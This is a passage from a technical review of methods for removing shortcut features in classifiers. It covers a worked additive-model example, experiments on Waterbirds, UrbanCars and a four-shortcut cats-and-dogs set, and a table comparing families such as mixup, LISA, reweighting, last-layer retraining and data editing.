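and the model adds the strengths of the features that point to the right label and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. It is right if the total is above zero. Removing a shortcut, by making it random in the training data, sets its strength to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

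Suppose the bird's appearance agrees with the label in 90% of examples, the background in 95% and a watermark in 85%. Their strengths are 2.2, 2.9 and 1.7. For pictures in which the bird itself is clear, the totals are:

| Picture | Nothing removed | Watermark removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.0 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
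| Only the watermark misleads | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

Removing the watermark makes the model fail on pictures where only the background misleads, because the bird outweighed the background only in combination with the watermark. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −0.7. Alavi proves that, in the model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy when the groups cover every combination of shortcuts. A benchmark that measures only some of the combinations can still show a decline.

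In this example, removing only the background is enough, because the bird is a stronger cue than the watermark. The rule therefore favours removing the strongest shortcut first.

The pattern also appeared in photographs when Alavi trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark added as a second shortcut. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled the model. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background did. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, to 85.8% with the watermark removed, and to 98.2% with both removed.

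Existing remedies can have the same side effect. On UrbanCars, JTT closed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading second objects to 16.4 points. The comparison doesn't include LISA, which in principle should also be at risk because its rules remove only the link between the label and the annotated attribute.

Balancing groups also gets harder as the number of shortcuts grows. In another experiment, Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs, each matching the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training pictures in which none of the four matches the label is 8,000 × 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or 0.05, so this group will usually be empty. PEEL with exact edits reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 43.6% for last-layer retraining, 34.4% for Group DRO, 0.2% for JTT and 0.0% for ERM.

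Those edits have to cover the right shortcuts. When they covered only four of eight shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four misled. The edits also have to be accurate. In the Waterbirds experiment with the watermark, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the background edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. The network tolerated more of these errors when the edits covered both shortcuts.

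How shortcuts interact in deep networks is still uncertain. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes reduce reliance on a strong one, and calls for further study.

### The families side by side

No study has compared every family of methods in one set-up. The evidence in this table comes from different experiments, so scores in different rows can't be reliably ranked against each other.

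| Family | What it changes | Attribute labels | Outside models | Cost | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixup | Blends random pairs | None | None | About the same as ERM | Leaves the shortcut as predictive as before | Mean of 60.0%, against 59.9% for ERM (Yang and colleagues) |
| LISA | Blends pairs chosen by label and attribute | Training and validation data | None | About the same as ERM | Adds little to balanced data | Level with reweighting on nine datasets (Yang and colleagues) |
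| SelecMix, Just Mix Once | Blends pairs chosen from a biased network's features or mistakes | None for training; validation data for Just Mix Once | None | A second network or training run | Picks the wrong pairs if the network doesn't learn the shortcut first | SelecMix beats LISA when conflicting examples are very rare (Hwang and colleagues) |
| Reweighting, resampling, Group DRO | How much each example counts | Usually training and validation data | None | About the same as ERM, or less with subsampling | Memorises tiny groups and can't help empty ones | Reweighting has the highest mean of the 12-dataset benchmark, 70.8% (Yang and colleagues) |
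| Last-layer retraining | The final classifier | Validation data | None beyond the pretrained network | Minutes after ERM | Needs core features that the network has already learned | 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA (Yang and colleagues) |
| Image editing | The background or the object | From none in training to all training data | Usually a segmenter or generator | Hours of marking or image generation | Failed edits, and shortcuts inside the object | 92.2% on Waterbirds with the rare groups removed (Roder and Schweighofer) |
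| Text and preference edits | Words, or which answers form a pair | Usually none, but some methods need a named shortcut | Often a language model | About five minutes per human edit, or many model rewrites | Repetitive edits can strengthen other shortcuts | Better accuracy on outside reviews with equal amounts of data (Kaushik and colleagues) |
| Meta-learning | Example weights, training tasks or features | From none to all validation data | A captioning model for SPUME | From minutes after ERM to several times ERM | Overfits a small second dataset | 1.0 point above last-layer retraining on average (Qiao and colleagues) |
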